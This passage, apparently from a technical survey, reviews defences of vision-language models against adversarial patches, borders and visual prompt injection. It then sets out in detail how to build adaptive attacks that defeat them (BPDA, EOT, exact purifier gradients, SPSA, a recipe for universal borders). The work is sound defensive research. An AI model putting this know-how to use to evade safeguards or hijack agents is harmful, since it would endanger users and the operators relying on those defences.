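Band voting and PatchCleanser both rely on counting identical labels. A VLM that describes a photograph may produce "a dog on the grass" for one masked copy and "a puppy playing in a field" for another. A program that compares the words would count these as different answers, so the answers in PatchCleanser's first round would almost never agree, even without an attack.

For some tasks, the defender can restrict the model to a fixed list of answers, as with yes-or-no questions, multiple choice or a shopping agent's choice among five products. The counting argument then works as it does for a classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that give one picture several labels, which is closer to describing a scene. A VLM could answer a fixed list of questions about what the picture contains, and the defence could treat each answer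 as a separate label.

Voting on free-form answers requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. A second language model can do this by sorting each answer separately into one of a fixed set of categories. If the sorting is deterministic, each attacked copy still changes only one vote, and the proof holds for the category. The proof doesn't cover the wording, so an attacker who controls one of the answers might still get a harmful link into a reply that belongs to the winning category.

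Comparing answers with each other is riskier. "A dog" may be close enough to "an animal", and "an animal" to "a cat", even though "a dog" is not close enough to "a cat". One answer the attacker controls could then join two groups or split one, which changes the count by more than one vote.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses both approaches but has no certificate. It rephrases the user's question, breaks each version into simpler questions, and combines the VLM's answers. For multiple-choice tasks it can take a vote, and for captions a language model summarises the answers. But the VLM answers every question about the same attacked image, so an attacker may have influenced all of the answers, as a pattern that is universal over questions is designed to do.

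#### Details smaller than the patch

Small details are another problem for PatchCleanser, however the defender counts. Its masks can completely hide any region no larger than the patch, so if the answer is a price on a small tag, at least one mask hides it. The image then fails the check unless the model guesses the price correctly.

An attacker who can put a patch anywhere can paste a different price over the real one. A better set of masks wouldn't solve this problem, because no defence can recover information that isn't in the image. Certificates against patches are therefore most useful for questions whose answers are visible in several parts of the image.

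### Randomised smoothing and high contrast

Randomised smoothing usually means adding fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the whole image and returning the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. The standard result is that the label can't change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

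where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The limit applies to the total size of the perturbation, whatever its layout. The defender estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

If colours run from 0 to 1 and the model still gives the same label 99% of the time under very heavy noise ($\sigma=0.5$), the guarantee covers perturbations up to a size of 1.16. Changing a single pixel from black to white exceeds that limit, with a size of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. The 6-pixel border from the purification example has a size of about 73, some 60 times the limit. Even faint noise of 8/255 over the whole 300 by 300 image has a size of about 16, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the usual universal perturbations either.

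Xu and colleagues list two adaptations of smoothing to vision-language models. PromptSmooth learns text prompts that keep a medical model accurate on noisy images, and Open-Vocabulary Certification speeds up the calculation for CLIP when the user adds new class names. Both make smoothing more practical for models that compare pictures with text, but neither makes the guarantee large enough to cover a high-contrast border.

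### SmoothVLM

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a voting defence for VLMs that write free-form answers. SmoothVLM makes several copies of the image, sets a random share of the pixels in each copy to black, and runs the VLM on each one. It then takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded and returns an answer from the winning side.

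Sun and colleagues tested it on 300 images with patches that worked against the undefended LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4. They blackened between 5% and 20% of the pixels and used up to ten copies. Attack success fell to between 0% and 5%, and the answers recovered 67.3% to 95.0% of the original content. Blackening pixels worked better than swapping their colour channels. When each image contained two patches, using more copies also reduced attack success. An attack averaged over random masks mostly failed too, though Sun and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might succeed.

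#### The assumption behind the guarantee

They call SmoothVLM certifiable, but its guarantee is of a different kind from PatchCleanser's. It assumes that the patch stops working with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once a share $q$ of its pixels is black. If each copy then defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least half of $N$ copies do so is

$$\Pr[X\ge N/2],\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\alpha),$$

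where $X$ is the number of copies that defeat the attack.

For ten copies, this is more than 99.9% if $\alpha=0.9$, but only 62% if $\alpha=0.5$. The arithmetic is sound, but Sun and colleagues estimated the fragility of patches using only ones they had made. An attacker who finds a sturdier patch lowers $\alpha$ and therefore the promised protection. The counting proof for bands does not depend on what the patch looks like or how it was optimised.

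The vote is also hard to reproduce in a real service. In the formal definition, a language model decides whether each answer means the same as the attacker's target text. Outside of tests, a defender normally doesn't know that text and would have to group the answers by meaning instead.

#### Near-zero success in a later comparison

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, tested SmoothVLM against faint noise over the whole image. Their attack makes the model do a different task from the one the user asked for. The user might ask whether any cutlery is visible, and the model would name an animal. They optimised the noise on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested it on that model and four others. SmoothVLM used five copies of the image with 20% of the pixels blackened. The table gives the lowest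 and highest attack success rates across the five models.

| Defence | COCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2–100% | 69.9–100% | 51.8–100% |
| Random resizing and padding | 4.9–24.5% | 16.5–38.8% | 12.8–35.3% |
| Random rotation | 9.8–22.6% | 22.3–35.0% | 14.7–32.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 5.9–12.8% | 16.5–19.4% | 6.9–24.5% |
| DPS | 0–52.9% | 6.8–71.8% | 0–55.5% |
| SmoothVLM | 0–1.0% | 1.0–3.9% | 2.0–9.8% |

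DPS queries the model with three cropped copies of the image and uses the answers to correct the model's reply to the full image. DPS was the least consistent defence, while SmoothVLM had the lowest maximum on all three collections.

Yang and colleagues apparently tested each defence on finished images, without optimising them again to defeat it. Their attack averages over a set of image transformations, but that isn't the same as optimising against a vote over five randomly blackened copies. The near-zero rates therefore don't contradict Sun and colleagues, who say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to noise with a small limit per pixel because they couldn't find a good defence against adaptive versions of it.

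These rates also don't include errors that the defence itself causes, such as misread lettering when a fifth of the pixels are black.

SmoothVLM has one advantage over the certified methods against borders and scattered patches, because it gives every pixel the same chance of turning black. The expected share of the pattern that disappears is therefore the same whether the attacker uses one region, forty or a frame. But when it blackens 20% of the pixels, about four fifths of a border stays visible in every copy. An attacker could optimise the border to work despite the missing pixels, and Sun and colleagues' experiments with patches don't show how hard that would be.

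## Can a second look at the image expose the attack?

PatchCleanser and SmoothVLM use the model's answers to masked copies of the image and never its answer to the original. Other defences keep the original image and test how the model processes it. They may query the model with cropped views or a reworded question, and some alter the pixels slightly and measure how the encoder's vectors change. Several of them work with closed models because they need only the model's answers.

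### Crops that correct the full view

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, noticed that VLMs are easier to sway when an image has been attacked. In their examples, a model shown a clean photograph answered correctly despite a false hint in the prompt. Noise in an attacked photograph made the model report a horse, and adding the hint "There is a bird" made it describe a bird. A warning in the prompt about possible attacks didn't help, but a correct hint restored the right answer.

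Their defence, DPS, gets its hints from crops:

1. Crop the image, and ask the model to describe each crop and answer the user's question.
2. Show the model the full image again, with the answers from the crops in the prompt.
3. Ask it to re-analyse the image and give a final answer.

The answers from the crops should be enough to change the model's original answer when the image is attacked, but not when it is clean, even if the crops missed something. DPS cut the average attack success rate by 76.3% across six datasets and three commercial models. At least half of those datasets use words written into the picture, which a crop can leave out.

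### Perturbing the image again

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that a little random noise moves CLIP's vector for an attacked image less than its vector for a clean one. They call this "false stability" and measure it as

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|},$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the incoming image and $n$ the noise. Test-time counterattack (TTC) uses this measure to decide whether to act:

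1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute $\tau$. If it is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and pass on the noisy copy.
2. Otherwise, take two steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation $\delta$ of at most 4/255 that moves $f(x+\delta)$ as far as possible from $f(x)$.
3. Add a weighted average of the starting noise and the two later versions to the image. The last version gets about 87% of the weight.

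This is the same kind of search that FARE uses to attack its training images. It needs no labels, but the defender learns only which vector to move away from. When CLIP chooses from a list of class names, leaving the wrong region may be enough to recover the right label. But a caption depends on the vectors of many cells, and moving them away from a wrong description won't necessarily produce the right one.

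Later work on CLIP found other weaknesses. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that relying only on gradients at the attacked image limits the counterattack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* calls TTC fragile under strong attacks, partly because its all-or-nothing threshold can't adapt to how badly an image is corrupted.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) reports that an attacked image's features become highly inconsistent as the defence progressively weakens some of the image's frequencies. The defence uses this inconsistency to correct the image.

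Test-time padding (TTP) pads the image and looks for attacks by checking how the embedding moves. Chen and colleagues class it as a method that detects an attack and then adapts to it, but they left it out of their comparison. Padding can change how pixels line up with the encoder's cells, as SmoothShift's shifts do. A faint pattern should then lose much of its effect, and the embedding should move further than it would for a clean image.

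### Results outside the original papers

Chen and colleagues tested DPS, TTC and CSR on LLaVA-1.5 with noise fitted to each image. They didn't adapt the noise to any of the defences, which should have made it easier to defend against.

| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 16/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.13 | 14.95 | 2.66 | 48.6% | 10.9% |
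| DPS | 104.16 | 13.99 | 2.83 | 43.8% | 12.0% |
| TTC | 111.14 | 37.04 | 3.91 | 47.3% | 15.2% |
| CSR | 112.33 | 71.27 | 38.73 | 46.9% | 24.2% |

DPS made almost no difference under attack and lowered the scores on clean images. On InternVL3.5, it cut clean TextVQA accuracy from 76.5% to 61.7%, so the model often changed its original answer, which Zhou and colleagues intended it to keep. TTC more than doubled the caption score at 4/255 but did almost nothing at 16/255, the usual limit for universal perturbations. CSR did much better on LLaVA-1.5, but on Qwen3.5 it raised TextVQA accuracy at 4/255 only from 4.4% to 4.9%.

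DPS did better in Yang and colleagues' tests, where the attacker tries to make the model carry out a different task. The table gives attack success rates on four models that were not used to optimise the noise.

| Model | COCO, undefended / DPS | ImageNet, undefended / DPS |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna version) | 90.2% / 32.4% | 69.9% / 30.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 90.6% / 14.7% | 94.2% / 21.4% |
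| BLIP-2 | 96.1% / 0% | 93.2% / 6.8% |
| BLIVA | 91.2% / 47.1% | 94.2% / 65.1% |

With DPS in place, the attack still succeeded on 52.9% of COCO images and 71.8% of ImageNet images against the version of MiniGPT-4 that Yang and colleagues used to optimise the noise.

Yang and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, count how often the attacker gets the intended result, so any other wrong answer counts as a success for the defence. Chen and colleagues' main attack only tries to make the answer wrong, and they score the quality of the answer instead. DPS could therefore block the attacker's sentence and still leave the user with a useless caption.

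The type of attack matters too. A crop can remove a written word, but if noise covers the whole image, every crop contains some of it. Cropping and resizing should still weaken the noise by changing how it lines up with the cells, so the answers from the crops may be fairly good. If they are, DPS probably fails in its last step, when the model processes the full attacked image again and the hints aren't enough to correct its answer.

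TTC's poor results have a simpler explanation. Xing and colleagues designed it to counter attacks on CLIP's classification loss, while Chen and colleagues attacked the answers of a complete VLM. Its counterattack, at most 4/255, is also small compared with the attack's noise of 16/255.

### Asking in other words

PDA, the defence from Xu and colleagues, combines answers to several questions without altering the image. In its full form, a language model that never receives the image writes five versions of the user's question and splits each into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15, and the language model combines each group of three answers into one. PDA then returns the majority answer among those five.

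PDA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 from 44.5% to 75.4% under noise of at most 2/255, compared with 70.3% for FARE. At 8/255, accuracy was still 72%, compared with 39% for the undefended model. PDA did not lower accuracy on clean images. Captions improved much less. PDA raised their score for matching reference descriptions from 0.753 to 0.774 under attack, while captions of clean images scored 0.858.

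Rewording the question seems to matter more than repeating it. Voting over repeated answers to the same question reached only 49% on VQAv2. This result makes sense if the noise is tuned to one wording, but attackers who optimise over many prompts, as in *Semantic Router*, can make a pattern that also works with new prompts. Those prompts all asked for a description, though, so PDA's narrower questions might still help.

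Xu and colleagues also tested attacks that average over PDA's rewordings. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 72% when the attack averaged over paraphrases, 70% when it averaged over the simpler questions, and 74% when it averaged over both. The last attack matches the defence most closely, so it should have lowered accuracy the most, but it lowered accuracy the least. A more thorough version might therefore push accuracy lower.

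PDA took 15.5 seconds per image on a larger version of LLaVA, against 4.5 seconds without a defence. A lighter version of PDA that votes over five rewordings took 5.5 seconds. Combining PDA with random changes to the image raised accuracy at 2/255 to 80%, which suggests that rewording the question and changing the image correct partly different errors.

### Asking another model

A defender can also ask a second VLM the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. This works only if the attack affects the two models differently. On COCO, Yang and colleagues' noise from one version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded on more than 90% of images for each of the four models in the table above. On TextVQA, noise from the same version succeeded on only 9.8% of images for Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different architecture. The second model should therefore have a different architecture from the first and, ideally,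 a different vision encoder.

An attacker can respond by optimising one pattern on both models, as Liu and Lao did with up to four. Models also often disagree without an attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 scored 22 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on clean TextVQA images, so the two must answer at least 22% of the questions differently. That is too many for a service to reject every image on which they disagree. An agent could instead compare the models' answers only before actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment.

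### Signs that a model should obey

It would be dangerous for a robot or a car to ignore every instruction in the image. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "TURN RIGHT" sign. It may direct a car around a roadblock, or an attacker may have put it there to send the car off a cliff. They call the difficulty of telling these cases apart "trust boundary confusion".

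Seven VLMs acted as agents in scenes where a user's instruction competes with either a helpful or a misleading sign. A sign counts as controlling the agent if the agent's plan moves closer to the sign's goal than to the user's. The models could read the signs but often ignored them when planning. Those with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences made the agents ignore helpful signs as well.

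Chang and colleagues' own defence uses several agents and separates perception from decision-making. It assesses how reliable a visual instruction is before letting that instruction influence the plan. They report that it preserved more than 95% of helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

That 3% is a summary figure for misleading injections and doesn't show how well the defence stops optimised noise on its own. Chang and colleagues found the undefended models highly vulnerable to such noise, and their defence uses randomised smoothing to offer a guarantee against it. If this is the usual Gaussian form, the guarantee would only cover changes far smaller than a high-contrast border.

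A border also contains no written instruction for the agents to judge. *Semantic Router*'s frame makes a model output "accelerate" at a red light. If a similar frame made the perception agent report a green light, the deciding agent would receive a report that looks legitimate. Separating the two roles helps only if the perception agent reports accurately or another source, such as a second camera, contradicts its false report.

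### Which crops contain the pattern

None of these studies compares borders, patches and scattered patches, but for crops we can work out what to expect from the geometry. If the defender takes 224 by 224 crops from a 336 by 336 image, every crop contains the middle 112 by 112 pixels. In general, if the crop width $c$ is more than half the image width $w$, every crop contains the middle $2c-w$ pixels in each direction.

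A small patch in one corner appears in only one of the four corner crops, so the model can still answer from the other three without interference. An 89 by 89 patch in the middle of the image appears whole in every crop. The model's answers from the crops might then match the answer the attacker wants, and DPS would present them to the model as supporting evidence. But resizing a crop to 336 by 336 pixels enlarges the patch by half, which may break a pattern optimised at one size.

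Smaller crops avoid sharing the middle of the image. If the defender cuts the image into quarters, a single small patch can sit entirely inside one, but an attacker using four scattered patches can put one in each. Each patch would then have to work without the other three, which is harder. In HardPatch, where the attacker fitted the noise to each image, one noisy region had a little over 40% of the effect of four on LLaVA-1.5's captions.

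A border appears in every crop that reaches an edge. A 224 by 224 corner crop contains parts of two sides of a 6-pixel frame, or about a third of the frame's pixels. A centre crop contains none of the frame, so the defender should always include one. If the border's width is known, answering from the inner crop alone guarantees that the border cannot affect the answer. DPS loses this guarantee because it then shows the model the full image again. A defender who needs the edges could compare the answers from the inner crop and the full image, and ask for confirmation when they conflict.

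PDA gets no such benefit from any layout, because the whole pattern is present for all 15 questions.

For TTC, contrast matters more than position. By the rough measure from the section on adversarial training, the 6-pixel border can shift the output about as far as whole-image noise of 9/255, which is more than twice the counterattack's limit. Xing and colleagues point out that a counterattack doesn't have to be invisible, so the defender could raise the limit. But a stronger counterattack would do more damage to any clean image mistaken for an attacked one.

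TTP's padding could move a border away from the cells the attacker optimised it for. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* also relies on attacks being fragile when the view changes. A border trained at many positions and sizes would be less fragile, and the embedding of an image with that border might move no more than a clean image's.

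## How should a defender attack their own defence?

A border optimised on an undefended model may fail against a defence only because nobody optimised it for that defence. Let $A(\delta)$ be the defended model's accuracy when every image carries the pattern $\delta$. The defender wants to know the lowest accuracy that any allowed pattern can cause, but a test with one pattern $\delta_0$ gives only an upper limit on it:

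$$\min_{\delta}A(\delta)\le A(\delta_0).$$

In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker chooses $\delta_0$ without considering the defence, so the true minimum may be far lower. An adaptive attack also gives an upper limit on this minimum, but usually a much tighter one.

### Defences that looked strong

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on misleading gradients, which make gradient-based attacks fail but leave the model vulnerable to other attacks. Some of these defences included steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. The rest ran the image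 through so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies of at most 9%, and broke the seventh partly. One of the six, a set of input transformations, fell to 0%. Chen and colleagues later took two of those transformations, total variation minimisation and bit-depth reduction, for their SmoothShift comparison. Adversarial training, which leaves the gradients usable, kept 47% accuracy.

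*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies, including Tramèr and colleagues (2020), that broke published defences with variants of known, simple attacks. Nasr and colleagues then attacked twelve defences that protect language models from harmful requests and from instructions hidden in text. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

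These were attacks on text, which is harder to optimise than an image because words can't be changed in small steps as pixels can. Nasr and colleagues describe their automated attacks as less reliable than projected gradient descent on images. A defender who works with images therefore has better tools for testing and less excuse for relying on old attacks.

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

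JPEG compression rounds numbers. A tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, though a slightly larger one would alter the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it doesn't change the image.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real defence when computing the model's answer and uses a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. If the defence $g$ returns an image close to the one it received, the simplest substitute is to pretend that it changed nothing:

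$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

The substitute makes the gradient slightly wrong in each round, so the attack usually needs more rounds. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker or stopped it from working, so the tester has to keep the real defence in the forward pass.

It is best to approximate as few steps of the defence as possible. Lin and colleagues used exact gradients for every part of JPEG except the rounding, which they treated as if it changed nothing. Similarly, the only step of SmoothShift that Chen and colleagues had to approximate was the choice of which neighbouring pixels to average.

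Treating the whole defence as if it changes nothing would be a mistake for SmoothShift. After a 3-pixel cyclic shift, this substitute puts each pixel's gradient 3 pixels away from where it belongs, so the attack would adjust the wrong pixels. The tester can avoid this by shifting the gradient back. Cropping needs no such correction because its gradient is already correct. If the defence cuts off the outer 6 pixels, a 6-pixel border has no effect, so its gradient is zero and the attacker has to move the border instead of adjusting its pixels.

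### Averaging over a random defence

For a defence that picks a random transformation $t$ each time, the attacker can know the range of choices but not the next one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average loss over that range. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_\delta L(f(t(x+\delta)))\big].$$

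In each round, the tester draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. If the tester draws too few, the average is noisy and the defence looks better than it is.

A universal attack can do this more cheaply than an attack on a single image. Suppose each round uses $B$ training images with $K$ random draws for each, so it computes $N=BK$ gradients. If $s_x^2$ is the variance between images and $s_t^2$ the variance between draws for the same image, the variance of the average gradient is

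$$\frac{s_x^2}{B}+\frac{s_t^2}{BK}=\frac{K s_x^2+s_t^2}{N}.$$

For a fixed $N$, this is smallest when $K=1$. A tester who can compute 32 gradients per round does better with 32 images and one draw each than with four images and eight draws each. The same applies to randomly chosen questions.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging gradients can fail against diffusion purifiers because the gradients for different random outcomes point in different directions. Its attack concentrates on the vulnerable outcomes. Later experiments with more accurate gradients cast doubt on how much this helps.

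### Exact gradients through a purifier

Diffusion purifiers use long computations and randomness. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), the strongest standard attack at the time failed against them because the gradients were unusable, the attack needed too much memory, and the purifiers were random. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) says that most developers of purifiers had treated BPDA as the strongest attack because it avoids computing gradients through the purifier.

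Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, show how misleading that was. To compute exact gradients without running out of memory, they save only the intermediate image after each denoising step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time to get its gradient. They found errors in earlier software that tried the same approach. In some versions, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. None handled purifiers that use the incoming image as a guide during denoising, which gives the gradient a second path back to the image.

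They attacked an image classifier on 256 small photographs from CIFAR-10, using noise of at most 8/255 and up to 100 rounds. The table gives accuracy for DiffPure and GDMP, a guided purifier. Purification is random, so they purified each image ten times at every check. The attack succeeds under the strict count if the classifier mislabels any of the ten copies, and under the majority count only if it changes the most common label.

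| Purifier | Attack | Strict count | Majority count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | none | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure | exact gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | none | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP | exact gradients | 7.0% | 16.8% |

A developer who tested DiffPure with BPDA and a majority vote would report 72.3% robustness, but a better attack on the same system leaves 39.5%. The method of counting matters nearly as much. A strict count, which treats the attack as successful if any purification fails, suits an attacker who can try repeatedly, for example by putting the same border on a thousand pages. If a border works in only 5% of purifications, independently, it has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten.

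With exact gradients, DiffHammer's method of concentrating on vulnerable outcomes left DiffPure with a majority accuracy of 38.3%, which differed from the ordinary attack's result by three images. Against GDMP, it did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving an accuracy of 25.4%. Kassis and colleagues conclude that accurate gradients make such special attacks unnecessary, and that the attacks' extra components can even disrupt the optimisation. A tester should therefore make sure the gradients are correct before trying a more sophisticated attack.

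The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.7%, but ordinary software doesn't compute the gradient of the guiding step unless the tester turns this on. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, majority accuracy fell to 25.8% and strict accuracy to 2.7%.

#### Smooth patterns and the majority vote

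Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. It limits perceptual distance, a learned estimate of how different two images look to people, rather than the change to each pixel. Broad changes survive the purifier's noise, which hides fine texture. With majority voting, accuracy under this attack was at most 0.4% on ImageNet and 3.1% on CIFAR-10. The attack also cut accuracy to 0.8% for a classifier that combined purification with adversarial training.

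Lin and colleagues' smooth patterns also remained largely visible after purification, yet the shopping agent usually chose correctly. Those patterns weren't designed to withstand the purifier, so the results don't conflict. A tester should still start some borders from smooth colour gradients and others from random noise. A 6-pixel border has little room for smooth changes across its width, but its colours can vary slowly along its length.

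All of the *DiffBreak* experiments attack classifiers, with a new perturbation for each image. A universal pattern is harder to find because it must work on many images, and a VLM's answer depends on more than one label. The percentages may therefore not carry over to borders on VLMs, but the same errors in computing gradients would affect tests on VLMs just as much.

### Attacks that use no gradients

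A tester should also run at least one attack that needs only the model's outputs. It works on closed systems, and it provides a check on the gradients. One such method, SPSA, was among the defence-unaware attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on SmoothShift. It changes all the pattern's colour values at once by a small amount $c$, each up or down according to a random vector $u$ of plus and minus ones, and then does the opposite:

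$$\hat g=\frac{L(\delta+cu)-L(\delta-cu)}{2c}\,u .$$

The attack moves in the direction where the loss is lower. A single estimate is mostly noise, so the tester averages many. Using the same images and the same random choices in the defence to measure the loss in both directions removes some of the noise.

Confined patterns suit this kind of search because they have fewer colour values to adjust. A 6-pixel border on a 336 by 336 image has 23,760, while faint noise over the whole image has 338,688. Giving each small block of the border a single colour would reduce the number further.

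Human attackers are worth including in the tests too. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A person testing a border might write an instruction in it or draw an arrow. Neither requires optimisation, and a defence tuned to coloured noise could miss both.

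### Signs that the attack has failed

When an adaptive attack does little damage, either the defence is strong or the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a broken attack:

- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the model beats one with full access.
- A practically unlimited budget still doesn't give complete success.
- Random guessing finds successful perturbations that the gradient misses.
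- A larger budget doesn't increase success.

Accuracy that rises with the attacker's budget is an even clearer warning, because a larger budget still allows every attack that a smaller one does. Another warning is an attack success rate that keeps growing with more rounds or random draws, as it did for SmoothShift and for one of Lin and colleagues' purifiers. The tester should keep adding rounds or draws until the success rate levels off.

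A similar sign appeared in the tests of DiffCAP and PDA, where an attack better matched to the defence did less damage than a cruder one.

Lin and colleagues' own check shows that these signs can be hard to interpret. They attacked ten web-shop pages with different budgets and computed exact gradients through two purifiers.

| Limit per colour value | Four-step DC | Fixed noise level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
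| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

DC's accuracy rises by five points between 16/255 and 24/255, which could easily be chance on ten pages. But tripling the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 barely helped the attack against either purifier, so the test is worth repeating with a longer attack on more pages.

An attack that shows none of the five signs may still be broken. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. The list doesn't cover every kind of misleading gradient, and Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that it might not.

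#### Reading the signs for a border

For a border, the attack budget includes width as well as contrast. If the attacker adds the pattern to the photograph, a wider border should work at least as well as a narrow one, because he can leave the extra pixels unchanged. The tester can start the search for a wider border from the best narrow one, with zeros in the new pixels. If the pattern replaces the pixels, the attacker can't leave the extra ones unchanged, so success could drop slightly. Still, AnyDoor's fall in success when its corner patches grew from 48 to 56 pixels may well be due to incomplete optimisation or to having only 40 training pairs.

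The limit to aim for also depends on the attacker's goal. If the border grows until it replaces the whole picture, every attacked image is identical, and a steering attack should succeed almost every time. A disruption attack should reduce the model's accuracy to its score on a blank picture. That can be well above zero, since VLMs can guess some answers from the question alone. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the product's photo in their web shop, the agent chose correctly on 21% of pages, about the 20% expected from guessing among five products.

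A defender can also check an attack on individual images by comparing it with a universal attack. With the same layout and budget, a pattern fitted to one image should harm that image at least as much as a universal pattern does. If the universal pattern does more harm, the individual attack is broken.

### Optimising one pattern through the defence

Nobody seems to have published a pattern for VLMs that is universal over images and optimised through one of the image-processing, purification or voting defences. The pieces exist, though. Let $P(x,\delta)$ be the image $x$ with the pattern in place, and $g_r$ the defence with its random choices $r$. The tester solves

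$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,q,r}\big[L\big(f(g_r(P(x,\delta)),q),\,y\big)\big]$$

over patterns that fit the layout and budget. A workable procedure is:

1. Divide the images and the questions into a training set, a selection set and a test set. Keep near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, in the same set.
2. Optimise a pattern on the undefended model and confirm that it works on new images. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing before it can test any defence.
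3. Fit patterns to a few single images through the defence. If this fails as well, check the gradients with an attack that doesn't need them.
4. Optimise the universal pattern through the defence, drawing new images, questions and random choices in every round.
5. Restart several times, from random colours, from smooth colours and from the pattern in step 2. Keep the pattern that does best on the selection set.
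6. Round the pattern to valid colour values, freeze it and score it once on the test set, with new random choices in the defence.

Scoring the restarts on the test set and reporting the best one would make the attack look stronger than it is. Underestimating the attack is more likely to mislead a defender. If the pattern succeeds on its training images but fails on new ones, it needs more training images, as Lu and colleagues' two-image pattern did, and its failure is little evidence that the defence works.

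The attack needs a manageable amount of computation. With 300 rounds and 16 images per round, one run computes 4,800 gradients. The four-step purifier took Lin and colleagues about a second per web page, and an exact gradient might take four times as long because every step runs again during the backward pass. The purifier would then add between five and six hours on one data-centre GPU. The 200-step version would add about ten days, or one day on ten GPUs. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of GPUs can defeat a defence in 24 hours, the computation required is not a reason to call the defence secure. A tester without enough computing power for the 200-step version can train the pattern on the four-step version and score it on the 200-step one, but should report the result as a transfer attack.

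If a language model labels each attack as a success or a failure, a person should check a sample of the labels. Nasr and colleagues found such automatic labelling unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

### What to change for each defence

Each defence family requires its own change to the optimisation.

| Defence | Change to the attack |
|---|---|
| Image processing | Train over every quality, shift, rotation and scale the defence can choose |
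| Purification | Compute exact gradients through all denoising steps, and include smooth patterns |
| Adversarial training | Make a new pattern on the retrained weights, with more rounds and larger steps |
| Locating and filling | Penalise detection, and compute the loss on the repaired image |
| Masking and voting | Average the loss over masked copies, and place patterns where the masks can't cover them |
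| Crops and rewording | Add up the losses for the crops, the full image and the reworded questions |
| Second model | Add the second model's loss |

For a defence that locates the pattern, the tester can minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,q}\big[L\big(f(R(x'),q),y\big)+\lambda\,D(x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image, $R(x')$ the image after the repair and $D(x')$ the detector's score. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker sacrifices to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues tried three weights against DisPatch, but a proper test would cover several orders of magnitude, including very small values. The detector usually makes a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, which has no gradient, so the tester can use BPDA with a smooth curve in place of the threshold.

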